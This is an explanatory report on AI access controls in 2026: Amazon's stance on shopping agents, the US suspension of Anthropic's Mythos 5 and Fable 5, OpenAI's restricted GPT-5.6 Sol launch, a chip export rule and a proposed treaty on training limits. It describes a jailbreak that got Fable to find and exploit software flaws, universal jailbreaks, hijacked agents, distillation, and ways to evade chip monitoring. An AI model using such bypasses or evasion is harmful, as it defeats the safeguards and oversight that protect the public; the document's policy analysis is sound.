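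Muse would also have a weaker defence than Comet under the August ruling. Comet's requests come from the customer's computer, while Muse browses from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so a court could decide that Meta itself is accessing Amazon's servers. Using a cloud machine keeps a hijacked agent away from the user's own files, but it may increase the company's legal risk.

### Whom the right to exclude protects

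Some of Amazon's reasons would apply to any careful website. A shop that can't distinguish agents from people will find it harder to detect stolen accounts, and poorly secured passwords could expose millions of customers. Sites need the power to cut off hostile programs quickly. They also provide a check on each agent that doesn't depend on its maker, which helps when the maker's own monitoring fails.

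Amazon also has a large commercial interest. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*, and advertisements are of little use to an agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Some customers would miss the recommendations, though others would be glad to skip them.

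Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, argued that agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Amazon has not always followed that principle. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, received orders from addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Amazon's experimental AI tool had copied her product listings, and Amazon was buying the goods for its own customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026).

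So the right to exclude protects both the public and the business, and the conditions a site sets can help show which of them a refusal serves. An agent might identify itself, use a token that the site can cancel, keep to a reasonable number of requests and ask its user to approve each purchase. If a site still refuses it, the reason is probably commercial. A commercial reason may be enough for a small shop, since customers can go elsewhere. It is harder to accept from a store as large as Amazon, which can use the same refusal to steer shoppers towards its own AI tools.

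Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, sees no easy answer. If every website could create legal barriers through its terms, people would risk liability for everyday browsing. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and he asks why the law shouldn't support those wishes. He expects site owners to claim more of this power than they need.

Amazon's refusal also protects only Amazon's site. Muse can take the same shopping list to another shop, perhaps one with weaker checks against fraud or hidden instructions. The user then depends on Sentinel and the approval at checkout.

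## The limits on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026

A company that hosts a model can cut off every user at once, while a shop can only block AI agents from its own website. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers after an order from the US government. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers at the government's request.

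In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic warned it could help hackers attack important computer networks. The company let only a select group use it, so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It provides this kind of access through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

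The warning alarmed officials in Washington. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had in effect told them he had created a cyber weapon. Sacks thought there was "some truth to it". On 5 May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

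### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, but the final version allows 30. The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* welcomes this change because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle.

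The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a vetting process. Classified tests would measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then voluntarily give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer would choose together. Under the order's wording, the government would see a model before even the first outside customers did, although news reports described the process as a check before public release.

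The order says that nothing in its section on vetting authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

### The shutdown and the return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. Fable was for general use, and Mythos went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

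At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that used national security export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning.

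On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, but said the government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. Hours later, Anthropic said it could bring back Mythos 5 for some US organisations. In a letter quoted in *Fable’s return and fallout*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said negotiations with Anthropic had made "significant progress". Fable was still unavailable at that point (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*).

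| Model | Limit began | Customers with access during the limit | How the limit ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | None | The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | None until 26 June, then more than 100 US companies and federal agencies | The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, when Anthropic was still seeking access for its other partners |
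| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 | The government approved a broad release, which began on 9 July |

Mythos came back before Fable even though it had fewer safeguards. The government could examine a list of the organisations that wanted Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

The Commerce Department approved GPT-5.6 after CAISI ran additional tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. For weeks before the public release, only partners vetted by the government had access, Quartz (2026) reports.

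### What central hosting made possible

Both models ran only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so Anthropic could withdraw them within hours, return Mythos to chosen organisations and add a new filter to Fable before anyone used it again. If the weights had been published, Anthropic could not have applied the order to copies that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic could give a named company access, but it couldn't tell whether a user was an American citizen, so an order aimed at foreigners shut out Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this would happen and wanted Fable offline for everyone.

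*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have let Anthropic obey the directive without disconnecting any Americans. They would also make future orders of this kind less disruptive in the United States, which might make officials more willing to issue them.

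### The security case and the response to it

The government has said little publicly about its reasons. Transformer relays an Axios report in which an official said the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. The administration feared that hostile users would jailbreak the models, bypassing their safeguards.

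Its immediate concern was a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Someone who had lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have got the same help from another model.

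Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and reached a similar conclusion. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that he found no risks beyond those of other public models and said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Stamos is also chief product officer at an AI security company.

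These findings are strong evidence that the Amazon technique was not very dangerous, but weaker evidence that Fable as a whole was not. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable has the same abilities behind its safeguards. A better jailbreak might have given users access to those abilities.

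The most serious kind of jailbreak is a "universal" one, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. On the day of the directive, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding one, but the company thought somebody probably would eventually. If officials wanted time to prepare for that, showing that the first bypass was minor doesn't fully address their concern, but they have not published evidence of a more serious bypass.

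Anthropic also objected to the standard the directive seemed to set. Every safeguard in the industry has a narrow weakness, so a rule that allowed a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument, but a government might reasonably be stricter with the model with the most dangerous abilities.

To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

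1. how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
4. how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two points. It might look more serious on the third, because it essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. A scale like this would have shown more precisely where Anthropic and the government disagreed. But several of the companies drafting it sell AI models, so a regulator would have good reason to run its own tests as well.

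### Whether the shutdown reduced the risk

As a way to cut off access, the control clearly worked. It is much less clear that anyone was safer as a result.

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The company had already set Fable's filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic believes the technique only got Fable to answer requests within that margin and never gave access to dangerous abilities. If so, the new classifier added little protection, and Anthropic admits that the classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often than the old safeguards did. The company reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to argue that the old ones justified a recall.

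The government may still have gained useful time. The order of 2 June gave several agencies 30 days to act on defending federal computer systems, a period which ended on 2 July, two days after the controls did. This fits the official's explanation to Axios. But in his public statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick described weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The quoted passage doesn't mention stronger government networks.

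### Legal authority and the chance to object

Shevlane's account of structured access allowed for governments setting general standards for who may use which capabilities. In June 2026, the US government instead used a law written for other purposes to make decisions about particular companies.

Before the directive, Just Security argued that the administration would need either an existing law or a new one from Congress to make licensing mandatory. The directive relied on export controls, so the government claimed an existing power. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Congress never explicitly authorised this kind of control over AI releases. Transformer also says that export control law was not designed for this purpose.

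The Center for American Progress also thinks the directive contradicted the order Trump had signed ten days earlier. In effect it did, because a programme is hardly voluntary if the government can remove the product of a company that declines to cooperate. The contradiction is less clear in the order's wording, because the promise not to create a licensing system covers only the order's own section on vetting, and another section preserves whatever powers departments have under other laws.

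The harder legal question is whether export controls cover a chatbot that people use on an American company's servers. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended after 18 days, which left very little time for a court to settle it.

Anthropic also had little to challenge. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and at first the company received only a spoken account of the evidence, so it had to work out which research had probably led to the directive. OpenAI had even less to challenge because it had received a request instead of an order. The Center for American Progress argues that Anthropic's experience served as a threat to other developers, who could see what might happen if they refused.

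Businesses left off OpenAI's list of roughly 20 customers were in the weakest position. OpenAI did not name the customers. The government had approved them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says only that it had shared their participation with the government. It isn't clear who chose them, but the government asked for the limit and decided when it would end.

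Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." Trump's political opponents were not the only critics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the order had created an involuntary approval system.

A long quarrel between the government and Anthropic makes the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Transformer, it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The later limit on GPT-5.6 suggests that their concerns went beyond Anthropic, although they treated OpenAI more mildly, possibly because it agreed to a request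 while Anthropic reportedly refused one.

Even so, several of the critics accept that governments should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer believes that private companies shouldn't decide alone which risks society has to bear. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but it worries that secret decisions are easy to abuse. It warns that under the current arrangement, the government could give one political party, but not the other, early access to a powerful model before an election.

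### Costs to defenders and customers

The directive cut defenders off from Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted for their benefit. Approved US organisations lost access for two weeks. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer, because the approval of 26 June covered only US organisations. Security teams outside OpenAI's small group waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI says is better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

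OpenAI said such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners, and should not become the long-term default. It accepted this one because it thought cooperation was the best way to reach a general release within weeks, and the release did come within weeks.

Ordinary customers had Fable for only three days before losing it for 19. Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so the number affected may have been very large. But few of them could have come to depend on it in three days, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do much more damage.

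The limits officially targeted foreign users, but foreign users lost access to Fable for no longer than Americans did. The lasting effect on them may be uncertainty, because businesses abroad now know that the US government can take away an American model without notice. Fortune (2026) reports that foreign customers may move towards models from their own countries. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told the magazine that reactive regulation of this kind has a "chilling effect" on research.

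FutureSearch produced some of the few figures for the financial cost by forecasting Anthropic's value 90 days ahead. In its pessimistic case, the company was worth about $627 billion while the ban was in force and about $720 billion after the government lifted it. The median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion, so the ban mainly lowered the pessimistic case. FutureSearch expected half to three-quarters of that loss to disappear once the controls ended. These estimates cover losses to Anthropic's investors but not the work that customers and defenders could not do.

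### The vetting process that remains

The administration completed its voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August, it met AI companies to discuss the details, which it did not plan to publish, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and who has been allowed to see it.

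The Next Web reports that the government gets a 30-day preview of advanced models, and that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework is not classified, so the administration could release it without revealing the tests or thresholds. Developers could then learn what the government expects of them before they have a model ready to sell.

Secrecy makes the process especially difficult for companies that were not at the meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that they may have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories are unhappy about this and that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

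Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a compromise in which officials keep the hacking tests secret but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government intends to review their models. Some developers could use the published measure to stay just below the threshold for review, but the classified tests could still catch a dangerous model below it.

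Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If such sharing stopped, the government that controls access to a model might also be the only one able to check it before release.

Anthropic has also committed to giving the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government tests. These steps should give officials better evidence before a launch and reduce the need for sudden recalls, but they don't give customers or rival developers any say.

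The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional power to overturn the decision. Such a law would still let the government act within hours, but would require it to explain its decision afterwards.

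## Enforcing the boundary through chips and data centres

The US government could take Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 because Anthropic hosted it centrally, but no company has that kind of control over all AI. Anyone with enough chips, money and skill can train a new model, and running an open-weight one takes just a few suitable chips. A government that wants to limit those systems has to control the hardware they run on.

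The Singapore Consensus estimates that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading closed models by 3 to 12 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. So if a company finds a dangerous ability in its new model and restricts it, the restriction allows time for repairs, but somebody else will probably publish a model with the same ability within about a year.

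People also get round the leading companies' controls. Some buy access from a reseller, so the company that runs the model has checked the reseller but not the user. Others train their own models on a closed model's answers, which is called model stealing or distillation. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The centre added that the attacks used no new methods and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

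### The November 2026 chip rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export control rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The bureau had decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley.

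Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and it covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule calls the chips "Super Intelligence" items because "Super Intelligence" is the government's new term for AI.

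Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

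Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 1,000 H100s, and the seller knows that the Singapore branch of a Shanghai company will rent them all. The seller needs a licence because the ultimate parent is Chinese and the chips exceed the threshold. If the data centre had bought the chips to serve a Norwegian bank and started renting them to the Shanghai company a year later, the data centre itself would need the licence. Splitting the chips between two sites wouldn't avoid the requirement if the sites were networked to work as one. But a company that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at each.

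The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case. It took a similar approach to direct sales in January, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China.

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt from this requirement if the sellers report the transactions. Data centres that already served companies covered by the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue serving them. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt from the remote-access requirement.

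The same rule formally repeals a January 2025 regulation that would have put export controls on some model weights. The government never enforced that regulation, but with it gone, the new rule controls the chips used to make a model and not the finished weights.

### How a breach would come to light

The rule requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to make the first checks on their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. These checks can catch a subsidiary that shares its parent's name. They are less reliable against a middleman who rents the chips under a local company's name and resells the computing time, because a chip does the same calculations whoever is paying. To detect the middleman, officials would probably need intelligence, a tip from an employee, or a mismatch in the sales records.

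Even physical shipments are hard to follow. Johnson mentions reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in chip deals with a company called Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, require more licences for their chips or downgrade their status in the export control system. The risk of these penalties gives a government with many data centres a reason to inspect them itself.

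So far, most of the reported effects are forecasts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually releases a major model every six months, expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes delays that have already begun, including one to GLM-5.5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. It attributes them to the chip rule and new measures against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also blames both.

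The Business Times and The News International published their reports only a week after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had nearly 12 weeks to apply for licences. The rule can't have cut off much computing power by then, although some operators may have acted early. If Chinese releases do slow down, the gap between open-weight and closed models will probably widen, and controls on closed platforms will stay useful for longer. The shortage also gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from China's growing chip industry, where American export rules have much less influence.

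The rule is meant to keep computing power from particular companies. It does not limit how large a model an American company may train or how the company uses it.

### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limits on every developer, including American ones. The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe building it with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction, and they want to postpone it until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades.

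The agreement would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that go into producing a model:

1. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
2. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval, and officials would monitor the training.
3. Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval.

These limits are low by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They also expect better methods to make models trained at the limit more capable over time.

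Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a 10²² FLOP training run takes about 18 days and a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes about five years. An unmonitored group of chips this size could therefore fairly easily complete a run that requires approval, but would need years to reach the scale that is banned outright. A Chinese company can rent about 760 H100s under the American rule without needing a licence, and with that many chips the larger run takes about 38 days.

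Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies do this using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because very few companies can make them.

Inspectors would then check whether each monitored data centre was training a model or only running one. At first they would need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could do some of this checking, which would allow fewer visits and more freedom for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on owners to register their chips voluntarily, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

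The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. In approved training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only known methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The ban is meant to allow specialised work, such as self-driving cars.

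| | US rule of November 2026 | Proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose AI work it limits | Companies from China and other embargoed countries | All developers, including American and Chinese ones |
| Main computing limit | A licence for data centres that provide them with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no more than 16 H100s together outside monitored sites |
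| Who checks | Chip sellers, chip factories and data centres check their customers | Inspectors and intelligence agencies check the chips and how people use them |
| Research | Controls chips and related technology, not AI research | Bans research on more capable general AI and on ways to defeat the monitoring |
| AI use that remains possible | Any use by companies outside the embargoed countries, and recommender systems for all | Existing models, specialised systems and small training runs |

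The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first executive council. Members would use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against countries that stayed outside or broke the rules, and could take stronger action to disrupt a project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit there is no political will for this yet, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

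### Why training is easier to monitor than use

The proposed agreement would let people run existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why that assumption matters so much. Barnett co-wrote the agreement with three others, so the paper, published in August, develops their case and is not an independent check on it.

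Training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it afterwards. If the world had ten million identical AI chips and a dangerous model took 100,000 to train, at most 100 groups could train one at the same time. Up to 1.25 million groups could run the finished model at once if each needed only eight chips.

An electricity company or a satellite would also have little trouble finding a large training site, because the chips alone in a group of 100,000 H100s can draw up to 70 megawatts. Eight H100s, however, draw under 6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles. They are below the agreement's limit of 16 too, so their owner wouldn't have to keep them in a monitored building.

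Once a dangerous model exists, it is very hard to get rid of. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Training also spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves earlier versions. A country that deleted every copy would have no way to prove this to its rivals. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, since the alternative is to watch even small groups of chips and check what each one is running.

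Whether monitoring large training sites is enough depends largely on which models count as catastrophically dangerous. Barnett includes models that could help develop a more dangerous successor, or that somebody could modify to do so. Under this broad definition, today's best models may already qualify or may soon. Mythos 5 is already very good at exploiting software flaws, and AI companies are trying to automate their own research. If a qualifying model already exists, monitoring could still prevent worse ones but would not be enough by itself.

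### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided that they had to. They could lose that ability because chips spread too widely to track, because dangerous models need less computing power to train, because somebody has already built a dangerous model, or because of political obstacles. Some of these changes are reversible, such as a country's refusal to allow inspections, but the discovery of a better training method is not.

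According to the estimates Barnett cites, better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need only 10²² in a little over four years at the slow end of that range, or in about 13 months at the fast end. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in under three weeks without using a monitored data centre.

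Another way round the limit is distributed training, which splits one training run between many separate groups of chips, each perhaps small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored groups, lowering the 16-chip limit, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Barnett acknowledges that a skilled opponent might hide the traffic.

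Political support for limits may also weaken as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and AI companies have more money to lobby against limits as they grow.

Barnett doesn't give a date by which governments must act. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance what a model will be able to do. The paper concludes that governments should prepare early with five measures that don't stop AI development:

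1. find out where AI chips are, and build location tracking into new ones
2. keep chip production in a few countries and companies
3. develop ways to tell training from other uses
4. require AI companies to report their models' abilities, incidents and stocks of chips
5. begin talks, especially between the United States and China, and share information about AI development

Barnett would also limit small buyers' purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres. This would extend structured access from models to hardware.

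Uncertainty about timing is a better argument for these preparations than for an immediate ban. Tracking chips is fairly cheap and would help with ordinary export controls even if superintelligence is far away. A premature ban on training would cost much more.

The American chip rule helps with the first two measures but may make the fifth harder, because the proposed treaty depends on China letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and the rule treats China as an opponent to hold back.

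### Objections to monitored data centres

Data-centre inspections would mostly involve machines, but a ban on research requires governments to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work, and officials would have to know roughly what all of them were doing. Scher and colleagues defend the proposal by arguing that countries already inspect nuclear sites and restrict publications on nuclear weapons, and they say the checks on researchers should be as unintrusive as possible.

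Scher and colleagues also argue that without a ban on research, progress would continue until an ordinary home computer could train a dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor everyone's computers or give up, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it were possible. This is a serious reply if training methods keep improving at close to the recent rate, but it does little to reassure researchers in a country where the police already misuse such powers.

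The same powers could help a government control its citizens or favour friendly companies. An executive council that began with only the United States and China would also give those two governments enormous influence over everyone else's technology. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course carries more, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They estimate that between one and ten people could hold that control. Controls by several countries, narrow legal powers and public reporting could reduce the danger of abuse.

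That comparison favours the treaty only if someone is likely to build superintelligence fairly soon without it. Anyone who expects progress to stall would be accepting new state powers to prevent something that may never happen. The secrecy around the June 2026 restrictions is a reason to include court review and disclosure in any law on chips from the start.

Evasion is the main practical objection. Smuggled chips may leave no useful records, and countries that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Owners could also tamper with the monitoring equipment. Barnett replies that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and that governments could use more intrusive checks if they stopped trusting the equipment. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, but this would stop all the useful work those chips were doing.

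Monitoring also doesn't stop a country that breaks the rules openly. The agreement would leave the chips in place, so such a country could start a huge training run at once, and other governments might have little time to react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give governments a decade or more of warning. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive plan because it lets people keep the benefits of existing AI, and they hope good verification and a firm response will be enough.

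No country wants to pause AI development alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Rivals would also have to prove that they had no hidden military data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other. Satellite images, electricity records and chip factories' records could reduce the number of inspections needed at secret sites.

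START showed that enemies can agree to inspections, but nuclear weapons are easier to recognise than forbidden computations. The chips in a permitted data centre can start training a banned model without any visible change to the building. The agreement therefore depends on monitoring technology that both sides trust. Barnett says the existing mechanisms must advance beyond prototypes before they can withstand attacks by a state.

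Restrictions on research would do harm even if everybody obeyed them. Scientists normally publish methods so that others can test and improve them, and a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because limiting only computing power would leave developers free to improve their methods. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. If somebody published another advance of that size, governments would have to lower the training limits and search for much smaller groups of chips, probably with very little warning.
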